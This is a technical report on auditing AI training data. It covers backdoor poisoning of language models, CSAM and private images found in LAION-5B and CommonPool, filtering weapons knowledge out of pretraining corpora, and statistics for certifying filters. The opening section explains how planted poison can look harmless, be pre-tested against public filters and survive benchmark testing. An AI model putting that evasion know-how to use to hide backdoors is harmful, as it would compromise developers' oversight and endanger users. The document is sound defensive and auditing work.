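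If a sample contains a recognisable poisoned document, the inspector can search the whole corpus for similar ones. Removing only the poisoned documents in a 1.2% sample would leave about 247 of the 250 in the corpus, because the sample would contain about three on average.

### Planted and accidental contamination

Accidental contamination usually grows with the size of the corpus. If one web page in 10,000 contains harmful text, a crawl ten times as large will collect about ten times as many such pages, and last year's crawl is a reasonable guide to this year's. The number of planted documents depends instead on what an attacker wants and can manage. It can be zero for years and then 250, so a series of clean corpora is weak evidence that the next one is clean.

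Random sampling still keeps the attacker from gaining an advantage by spreading the poisoned documents out or clustering them, as long as the inspector draws documents individually from the final corpus and the attacker can't predict the draw.

Selecting documents at random doesn't help a detector recognize the poisoned ones. Developers measure a detector's sensitivity on known harmful examples. That can be a fair test for accidental contamination, because nobody wrote those documents to evade the detector. An attacker can choose documents that look harmless, and can run a publicly available filter on them before posting, as Graf and colleagues assume in their threat model. A detector that catches 95% of known examples may catch none of the attacker's documents.

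A detector that misses one planted document is also likely to miss the others. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each of 250 documents, it would almost certainly catch some. But if 50% is the chance that it can detect this attacker's method at all, there is a 50% chance that it misses all 250, and planting more documents of the same kind doesn't change that.

### What can replace the sample

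Software can screen every document, which removes the risk that a sample misses the poison. The developer can also discard whatever the software flags. Discarding the most suspicious 1% of 200 million documents loses two million of them but takes no expert time. The weakness is that the filter may miss too many poisoned documents. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless, the filter has to remove at least 60% of them when an attacker plants 250, and at least 99% when the attacker plants 10,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

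Existing filters may not remove planted text at a higher rate than ordinary text. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through standard language and quality filters. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of those with natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. Rewriting the corpus with software removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

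*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) examines a different kind of screen, based on training loss (the model's error on each example). Models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than harmless ones, and most examples with a low loss were poisoned. Some harmless examples had similar losses, so no fixed cut-off separated the two groups exactly. Screening every item this way can reduce the number of poisoned items, but a developer can't state how many remain without knowing the screen's sensitivity to the specific attack.

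Controlling sources helps even when nobody can recognise the poison, because it limits who could have planted any. Suppose a developer can show that outsiders had no opportunity to write or alter 150 million of the 200 million documents. Any documents they planted must then be among the other 50 million, which reduces the sample needed to draw one of 250 from 2.4 million to about 600,000. This depends on accurate records of who could change each document. Even a reputable site may publish comments from strangers, and Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Provenance records can show who had access to a document, but they don't rule out poisoning by an insider or through a compromised account.

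Testing the trained model measures the behaviour that matters without inspecting the corpus, but backdoors are designed to stay hidden in such tests. The poisoned models in *PoisonForge* scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard benchmarks, and those of Hu and colleagues also matched clean models. Thousands of ordinary prompts without a failure are no evidence of how the model responds to a trigger the tester never tried. Methods that try to reconstruct triggers or find traces of them inside the model can provide evidence of a backdoor, but they may miss one.

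Anthropic points out one advantage for the defender, who can adapt and inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. A developer who keeps the corpus can search it again whenever a better detector appears. For agents, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking actions before they run. Such a check can block a harmful command whatever triggered it, even if nobody has found the 250 documents.

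## Illegal and private images found in public image datasets

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public image dataset, contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled the dataset from Common Crawl, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The dataset had 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image, a caption and automatic scores, but not the image itself. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 entries as CSAM, or about one in 5.8 million. By comparison, 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 200 million are one in 800,000, a rate about seven times as high.

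### How the Stanford team searched

Viewing or searching for CSAM is a crime in the United States, so the researchers could not produce the reference labels themselves. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used a combination of proxies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such images, checked the results.

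Thiel explained the order of the steps in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). He started with LAION's safety score, a classifier's estimate of how likely an image is to be sexually explicit. He sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. C3P then checked the matches and removed any false ones.

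Next, the team used the numerical description of each image that came with the dataset to find entries similar to the confirmed images. They checked these nearest neighbours with PhotoDNA too. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, scored images that PhotoDNA did not match, and C3P reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Finally, the team compared fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the US.

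According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, a nearest-neighbour search starting from 27 matches in one segment of the dataset found 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those, or 4.5%, about 260,000 times the confirmed rate in the whole dataset. The 88 hits were copies of only 43 different images.

The team found 3,226 suspected entries, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, as reported in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The 2,218 unconfirmed entries were not necessarily false alarms, since C3P confirmed matches only "where possible", according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

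### Why a random sample would have failed

By the finite-batch formula, a sample needs about 17.4 million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 1,008 abuse images in a dataset of 5.85 billion. A sample of one million would have had an 84% chance of including none, and the zero-finding bound would then still have allowed for about 17,500 abuse images in the dataset.

PhotoDNA accepted five links per second by default. At that speed, checking 17.4 million links would take 40 days, and checking the whole dataset would take 37 years. Thiel's team instead checked hundreds of thousands of links, chosen because they looked suspicious, so the hit rate among them can't be used to estimate the rate among the billions of others.

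Random sampling would have worked on NudeNet, a much smaller collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images it knows or suspects to be abuse images or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. That is about one image in 1,000, so a random sample of 3,100 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, though finding it would have required someone who could legally check the sample. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

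### What a hash match can establish

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, is a fingerprint that matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash also matches images that look very similar, as Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains. PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash, so it can recognise a copy that someone has resized or compressed.

Accidental matches between cryptographic hashes are so unlikely that they can be ignored. MD5 has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Comparing 16.2 million listed hashes with 5.85 billion images makes about 9.5 × 10^16 pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 3 × 10^−22. Errors can still occur, mostly because someone put a harmless image on the list.

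Perceptual hashing needs a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images. Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for known CSAM before training its models, and in 2025 it reported 1,098,047 suspected images and videos to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them (0.4%). The company retracted the rest.

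Even this scan had a low false positive rate. If Amazon scanned at least two billion items, it flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800. Nearly all the flags were wrong because actual CSAM was far rarer than that.

The public misunderstood the raw count of reports for months. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, describes how the press assumed that 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 were about AI-generated images. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that these reports came from scans of training data. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, and NCMEC had learned this only the week before.

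A loose threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data but a poor choice for automatic reports to a child-protection hotline, whose staff have to deal with every false alarm.

Strict hash matching has the opposite weakness, because it finds only images that some organisation has already catalogued. The number of confirmed matches is therefore a lower limit on the number of abuse images. Matching can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows the total number of abuse images. Thiel called the report's count "inherently a significant undercount", citing incomplete hash lists, dead links and the limited accuracy of the safety scores.

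About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If those links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the true figure would be about 43% higher for that reason alone. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what the team had found, which would mean a miss rate of 50% to 80%. This estimate shouldn't go into a certificate because it is an expert's guess.

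### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared hashes it had stored in early 2023 with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, a British hotline) and Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many are probably dead.

The number is an upper bound only for images on those lists, so it excludes abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Dead links also matter when assessing what a model learned, because a link that was dead in 2024 may have worked when a developer downloaded the images in 2022.

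LAION's comparison may also have missed altered copies, because it used cryptographic hashes, which change with any change to a file. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied matched. Some of the others may not have matched because websites had re-encoded their images between the two dates.

LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both a safety score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. A stricter version of the dataset lowers the cut-off to 0.45 and drops about 176 million. This broad filter could catch abuse images that are not on any list, and it removes only 1% to 3% of the dataset. Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion pairs, a larger drop than these removals account for.

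The evidence for the 0.95 cut-off is weaker than it looks. LAION chose it because nearly all the matches scored higher, but Thiel had started his search with the highest-scoring links. Such a search will find most of its matches among high-scoring links, even if many other abuse images have low scores. Matches from C3P's list would be better evidence because LAION compared that list with the whole dataset, but LAION doesn't report those matches' scores separately.

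### The CommonPool audit

Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset, and LAION removed some of the photos. No child-protection agency keeps hash lists of ordinary family photos, so finding private images on a large scale requires a method other than hash matching.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. The team used a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. Software extracted any text in the images, and a Microsoft tool called Presidio searched that text and the captions for names, identity numbers and other personal details. The team also searched for keywords, then inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

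Presidio flagged about 2,800 government identity numbers in the text from the images, which would scale up to 2.8 million in the full dataset. The manual check was essential because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits or letters for identity numbers.

Hong and colleagues confirmed images of passports, credit cards, driving licences and birth certificates. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public presence online. That is about one image in 94,000, so a random sample of this size would be expected to contain more than a hundred. At the confirmed rate of CSAM in LAION-5B, the same sample would be expected to contain only about two CSAM images, with an 11% chance of none.

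Because the subset is a thousandth of the dataset, each confirmed item in it stands for about 1,000. The sampling error depends on how many items the team confirms. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the intervals are as follows:

| Items confirmed in the subset | Estimate for the dataset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
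| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 to 18,400 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 81,000 to 122,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 939,000 to 1.06 million |

These intervals don't account for items that the detectors missed. The audit focused on English, and Presidio misses personal details that don't fit its patterns. 21.4% of the links also failed to download. If the missing images contained résumés at the same rate as the rest, a download made when every link worked would have contained about 27% more résumés than the count from the surviving images. All these errors make the estimate too low, so Hong and colleagues present their figures as minimums. These minimums are enough to show that the dataset has a privacy problem, but certifying it would require a maximum.

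CommonPool's creators tried to protect people's privacy by having the download script blur every face that a detector had marked. *DataComp* (2023) acknowledges that the detector can fail. In the creators' own test, it missed 9.5% of faces.

Hong and colleagues noticed the problem while examining captions that linked a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Faces appeared in 139 of the images with these captions, but the detector had marked faces in only 119. The miss rate was therefore 14% (95% interval roughly 9% to 21%), which is compatible with the creators' figure. The 14% rate doesn't necessarily apply to the whole dataset, because those 139 images weren't a random sample of images with faces.

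For the full dataset, the team estimates that the blurring tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces, or 0.8% of all the images.

### Estimating what two detectors both missed

An inspector can measure a proxy's misses directly by reading a random sample of the unflagged pool, but that takes too many readings when harmful items are extremely rare. An alternative is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later make a second catch and count how many in it are marked. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

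Two detectors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose detector A finds n1 harmful items, detector B finds n2, and m items appear in both sets. If the detectors work independently, the share of B's items that A also found, m/n2, estimates A's sensitivity, n1/N, where N is the unknown total. Solving for N gives

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

Say detector A finds 400 harmful items, detector B finds 300, and 200 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. The detectors found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different items, which leaves about 100 that neither found. The estimated sensitivity is 200/300, or 67%, for A and 200/400, or 50%, for B. Sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 566 to 634 for the total.

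An expert has to confirm the items first. If each detector also had 50 false positives, with none in common, the formula would give 450 × 350 / 200, or about 788.

The independence assumption causes more trouble because detectors tend to find the same easy items, such as an explicit image with an explicit caption. In a batch with 1,000 harmful items, half easy and half hard, two detectors might each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each would find 450 + 50 = 500 items. Even if their errors were independent within each group, both would find the same 405 easy items and 5 hard ones. The formula then estimates a total of 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610 harmful items. Since the detectors found 590 different items, the inspector would conclude that they had missed about 20, when they had actually missed 410.

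The size of the error depends on how often both detectors find the same item. Independent detectors with sensitivities s1 and s2 would both find a given item with probability s1 × s2. If easy items raise that probability by an amount c, the formula gives on average about N × s1s2/(s1s2 + c), where N is the true total. In the example, s1s2 is 0.25 and c is 0.16, so the estimate is 61% of the true total. If the detectors specialise in different items, c is negative and the estimate is too high.

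Estimating the easy and hard items separately would correct the error in the example. The formula gives 450 × 450 / 405 = 500 for the easy items and 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 for the hard ones, for the correct total of 1,000. In practice an inspector may not know which items are hard, although language or source might be a rough guide. The estimate for the hard group is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 200, because it relies on only five shared items.

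Methods for estimating unseen species extend the idea to several detectors. The statistician Anne Chao developed a formula that uses f1, the number of items that exactly one detector found, and f2, the number that exactly two found. With t detectors, the number of items they all missed is at least about (t − 1)/t × f1²/(2 × f2). If exactly one of five detectors found each of 120 items, and exactly two found each of another 60, at least 96 more are probably missing. A large number of items found only once suggests that many remain undetected. The estimate is a minimum because some items may be too hard for any of the five to detect.

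LAION's figures allow a rough calculation with real data. C3P's list matched 1,129 links, Thiel's matched 1,714 and the IWF's matched 18. These add up to 2,861, but only 2,236 of the links were distinct, so C3P's and Thiel's lists must have shared between 607 and 625 links, depending on how many of the IWF's 18 were also on the other lists. The formula then gives a total of about 3,100 to 3,200, around 900 more than the lists found.

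That estimate is probably too low, because the lists were not independent. Thiel had drawn on C3P's data, and C3P had checked his matches. Links that wrongly appeared on one list would raise the estimate, and LAION did not inspect the linked images. Both lists consist largely of known images, so the estimate also provides very little information about abuse images that no organisation had catalogued.

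## Filtering dangerous documents out of pretraining data

Developers who want to keep knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons out of a model screen the pretraining corpus by subject. Hash matching finds images that some organisation has already catalogued, but no comparable catalogue exists for text about these weapons, and the same facts can appear in a journal article, a lecture or an exam question. Software scores every document, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. The remaining documents go into training, including any dangerous ones the filter missed.

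### Keywords, a classifier and a threshold

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in detail. The team screened about 410 million web documents for dual-use biology, meaning research that serves medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on risky topics, then kept the 6,178 terms that were more common in those papers than in general biology papers. In the first stage, a program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, which made up 91.6% of the corpus, go straight into the training set.

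The second stage is a classifier, a small language model the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It runs only on documents that the keyword search flagged. Many of these are harmless, because the keyword list includes ordinary laboratory terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

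The threshold determines how much data the developer loses. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the documents for annealing, a final phase of training on higher-quality text. The team chose a much lower threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million documents.

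Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report on Anthropic's experiments with filtering out harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of detector, from a search for the names of dangerous agents to a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful content. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They chose a threshold of 0.939, which isn't comparable with 0.0105 because each classifier has its own scale. They don't state what share of the corpus the filter removed.

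*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which can spare the harmless parts of a document that also contains dangerous material. Not every developer screens specifically for weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs.

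### Why the filter reads every document

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a rule for deciding how much of a delivery to inspect. Let p be the prevalence of defects, k1 the cost of inspecting one item, and k2 the cost of letting a defective item through. If the manufacturer inspects a share f of the items and inspection catches every defect, the average cost per item is

f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2.

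This is a straight line in f, so inspecting part of the delivery never costs less than the better of inspecting all of it or none of it. The manufacturer should inspect everything if p is greater than k1/k2 and nothing if p is smaller.

Most of the numbers in this example come from the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, filtering the 500 million pretraining and annealing documents cost about $6,000, or roughly a thousandth of a cent each. The team also used a language model to label about 75,000 of the web documents that the keyword search had flagged, and 11.4% were labeled risky. If that sample was representative, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million flagged documents were risky, so the prevalence of risky documents in the corpus was at least about 1%.

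Suppose an expert charges $1 to read a document, and each risky document left in the corpus causes $10 of expected harm (an invented figure). For the expert, k1/k2 is 10%, well above the prevalence, so the developer should not hire experts to read the corpus. Reading all 410 million documents would cost $410 million and prevent about $39 million of harm. Reading a random tenth would cost $41 million and prevent about $3.9 million. For the filter, k1/k2 is about one in 870,000, far below the prevalence, so the developer should run it on every document.

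The basic rule ignores the filter's mistakes. A filter with sensitivity s prevents only that share of the harm, which raises the break-even prevalence to k1/(s × k2). At 80% sensitivity, this is still about one in 690,000. False positives matter more here, because discarding all 34.5 million flagged documents would also remove about 30.6 million harmless ones. The filter is therefore worth running only if a harmless document is worth less than about $1.30 to the developer.

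Deming's rule assumes that every miss does the same harm and that the inspector knows the prevalence. The first assumption fails for data poisoning, where 100 documents may have no effect and 250 may install a backdoor. The second fails once the filter has run, because nobody knows how many dangerous documents are left in the unflagged pool, but sampling the pool can provide an estimate.

### Sensitivity on test documents

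Developers can also estimate how many dangerous documents the filter missed from its sensitivity on documents with known labels. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword search caught 98% of the risky documents in a test set. They infer that the filter probably removes the vast majority of such documents, but the test set makes this inference weaker than it looks.

Of the 10,809 risky documents, 9,782 were scientific papers or rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles, and the other 1,027 were web documents. The keyword search caught 98.02% of the papers and rewrites, and 98.21% of the whole set. But the team had drawn the web documents from those the search had already flagged, so the search could not miss any of them. Including them accounts for the whole difference between the two rates.

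The 98% figure therefore applies only to papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, and to rewrites of those papers. It doesn't show how well the filter catches web pages that explain a dangerous technique without technical terms. This makes the number of missed documents very uncertain. If the filter caught 3.9 million risky documents, it missed about 80,000 at a sensitivity of 98%, but nearly a million at 80%.

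Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless examples were its answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions about weapons from a version without the usual refusals. On these documents, the fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). A score of 0.94 is compatible with any sensitivity from about 89% to 100%.

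Their results also show how poorly such a test can predict performance on real documents. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96. But when the team added it as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones. They also checked a sample of flagged documents by hand and found that the documents matched the content they wanted to remove. This is good evidence of precision, but checking only flagged documents can't show what the classifier missed.

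A classifier's errors can also go unnoticed when the evaluation relies on the same classifier. *DETER* (2026) studies ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, and uses one classifier both to select training data and to define part of the evaluation. Because the two may share blind spots, it also uses external texts and benchmarks.

### What the filters did to dangerous knowledge

A developer can also judge a filter by training a model on what remains and testing what the model knows. Both teams used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can beat random guessing without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a "cloze"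 version, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered data:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
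| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters brought the cloze score close to chance, with little or no loss of general knowledge. Scores on the multiple-choice version fell less, perhaps because the models could still exploit patterns in the options.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance. Performance on harmless tasks did not drop significantly. They used a different model and different questions, so the comparison doesn't show which filter missed more dangerous documents.

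A low test score can also be easy to reverse. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining, though they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. But in *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that developers of such models can't rely on filtering alone, because an attacker can reverse its effects with relatively few resources. These experiments cover different subjects and measure knowledge differently, so they don't directly contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result, but they make it risky to assume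 that filtering will give the same resistance elsewhere.

The effect of filtering may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power, in models with 1.8 billion parameters.

### When more slips through

For a certificate, it matters how quickly dangerous knowledge returns as the filter misses more documents. The table above partly shows this. Adding the classifier lets some documents back in, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this slightly weakens the suppression of risky knowledge. But the differences are small and not always in that direction, and some may be due to chance because each row has only one model. Most of the readmitted documents are also harmless, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the risky ones.

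*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varies the error rate directly, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It uses inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks for it. The researchers swapped good and bad responses to imitate a filter's mistakes. Missed bad responses increased leakage of the unwanted behaviour at every error rate tested. At the highest rate, they raised leakage of dangerous medical advice by about 43 points on a 100-point scale, while false positives reduced it by about 9 points and both kinds of error together raised it by about 25.

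O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific facts because few documents contain them, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. If they are right, a developer can't use the leakage figures to set a limit on missed weapons documents. *DETER* also leaves open the effect of classifier quality. A developer can find out how many dangerous documents a filter might have missed, but has no firm basis for calling that number safe until someone measures this effect for the model and subject in question.

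### The elusion test

Lawyers developed a test for a similar problem. In US litigation, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the case, and a large company can have millions of emails to search. Software selects the emails that are likely to be relevant, and lawyers review them. To check the software, the lawyers also read a random sample of the emails it left out. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate, and multiplying it by the number of emails left out gives an estimate of how many relevant ones the search missed. If the rate is too high, the lawyers search again.

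Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn this practice into a certificate with exact limits. They first prove that no amount of checking flagged documents can replace the sample. Suppose a filter flags 50 million of a billion documents, and experts read all the flagged ones. Two corpora could have identical flagged documents, while the unflagged documents are all harmless in one corpus and all harmful in the other. The experts' results would be the same for both, so any upper limit on missed harmful documents calculated from those results would also be the same. To be valid for the second corpus, that limit has to be 950 million, which is useless because it is the total number of unflagged documents.

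Ruling out the second corpus requires additional information, such as the filter's sensitivity on a test set, even if a developer can reasonably doubt that such a corpus exists. The certificate then depends on whether the test documents resemble the ones in the actual corpus. An elusion test avoids that assumption by sampling the unflagged pool itself.

Even a small test can expose a bad filter. Suppose a filter caught 25 million harmful documents and its developer claims a sensitivity of 98%. About 510,000 harmful documents should then remain in the unflagged pool. If the true sensitivity is 80%, 6.25 million remain, or one in every 152 unflagged documents. A random sample of 500 unflagged documents would then have a 96% chance of including at least one harmful document. At 98% sensitivity, the chance would be about 24%, so finding a single harmful document would be a reason to read more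 of the pool.

### What 10,000 clean labels establish

If experts read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged documents and find none harmful, the zero-finding bound on prevalence in the unflagged pool is about 0.03%. In a pool of 950 million, that is up to about 285,000 missed documents. If the filter caught 25 million harmful documents, its sensitivity is at least 25 / (25 + 0.285), or about 98.9%.

The limits loosen if the experts do find harmful documents:

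| Harmful documents among 10,000 labels | Upper limit on the missed count | Lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 451,000 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 598,000 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 1.61 million | 93.9% |

The sensitivity is high in every row because the filter caught so many documents. If it had caught only 285,000, the same clean sample would guarantee a sensitivity of about 50%. Whether 285,000 missed documents are acceptable depends on what they contain and how many a model must see to learn something dangerous.

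To show that fewer than 250 dangerous documents remain, the experts would have to read about 11.3 million unflagged documents and find them all harmless. This number comes from the finite-batch formula, 950 million × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)). At a minute per document, the reading would take one person about 94 years of full-time work.

Choosing the documents better can't reduce this by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound is on the order of the pool size divided by the number of missed documents to rule out. Here, that is at least 3.6 million labels on average, at the same error rates as before (5% and 1%). The bound holds even if the experts also read every flagged document.

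The filter barely reduces the number of labels the audit needs. Without it, the experts would need about 11.9 million labels from the full billion documents, only 5% more than after filtering. Filtering may remove nearly all the harmful documents, but the experts still have to sample from a pool almost as large as the original corpus. A filter that flagged more documents would reduce the number further. If it flagged 80% of the corpus, sampling the unflagged pool would take about a fifth as many labels as sampling the whole corpus for the same limit.

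The auditor can find the filter's misses more easily by dividing the unflagged pool into groups and reading more documents from those where misses are likely, such as documents that scored just below the threshold. But the rest of the pool still needs its own sample. If 900 million documents have very low scores and the auditor reads 5,000 of them without finding any harmful ones, the 97.5% upper limit on the number of harmful documents in that group alone is about 664,000.

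### When nobody has read the flagged documents

The calculation of sensitivity assumes that 25 million of the flagged documents are known to be harmful. In practice, developers usually discard flagged documents without reading them all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore propose a second sample, from the flagged pool. If L is a lower limit on the number of harmful documents caught and U is an upper limit on the number missed, the sensitivity is at least

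L / (L + U).

For 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow each of the two limits a 2.5% chance of error. Suppose experts read 1,000 of the 50 million flagged documents and find 500 harmful. The lower limit is about 46.9% of the flagged pool, or 23.4 million documents. With 10,000 clean labels from the unflagged pool, the stricter error allowance raises the upper limit on the missed count from 285,000 to about 350,000. The sensitivity is at least 23.4 / (23.4 + 0.35), or 98.5%.

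Reviewing a sample of 1,000 documents instead of all 50 million adds less than half a percentage point of uncertainty. Almost all the remaining uncertainty about how many dangerous documents the filter missed comes from the unflagged pool, so the auditor should take most of the labeled sample from there.

### Freezing the filter before the audit

As with any acceptance rule, the developer has to finalize the filter before seeing the audit labels, and a revised filter needs a newly labeled sample. If an audit finds three missed documents about one toxin and the developer adds the toxin's name to the keyword list, the old sample will appear clean, but only because the developer chose the keyword to catch those three documents.

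Even a pass-or-fail audit of a filter gives the developer some information. A developer who changes the filter after each failure and reuses the same sample can eventually pass by chance.

The developer can still compare several thresholds under this rule if it chooses them in advance. One method is to divide the permitted error among them. With ten thresholds and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.5%, and the number of clean labels needed for a limit of 1% rises from 299 to 528. The filters can share one sample because any document that a strict filter leaves unflagged is also unflagged under a looser one. The sample must be large enough to include 528 documents from the smallest unflagged pool.

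A second method avoids the increase if the developer also fixes the acceptable missed count in advance. The auditor tests filters from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. The developer uses the last filter that passed, which discards the fewest documents of those that passed. Each test can use the full 5% error because loosening a filter can only increase the missed count. The auditor can approve an unacceptable filter only by wrongly passing the first one that exceeds the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

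For example, a developer could set a limit of 300,000 missed documents and test filters that flag 8%, 5% and 1% of the corpus, in that order. If the first two pass and the third fails, the developer can use the 5% filter. It can't then raise the limit to 500,000 and approve the 1% filter based on the same tests.

### When the audit labels contain errors

Experts may also fail to recognise a harmful document. If their errors are independent, the auditor can correct for this as with a proxy, by dividing the upper limit by a minimum sensitivity. With a minimum sensitivity of 90%, the limit of 285,000 becomes about 316,000. Wrongly labelling harmless documents as harmful only makes this limit more cautious.

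False alarms by the experts are a greater problem for the two-sample estimate of sensitivity. They raise the apparent number of harmful documents in the flagged pool, which makes the filter look better than it is. Requiring a minimum sensitivity from the experts doesn't correct this, so the auditor also needs a limit on their false positive rate or a second review to settle doubtful cases.

Dividing by a minimum sensitivity could make a very large audit practical. Suppose a language model can recognise at least 80% of the harmful documents that the filter missed, and its errors are independent. The model would have to check about 14.1 million unflagged documents to rule out 250 missed harmful ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the documents it checked, experts would have to read about 141,000, which would take one person a little over a year instead of 94 years. Any mistakes by the experts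 would increase the required sample.

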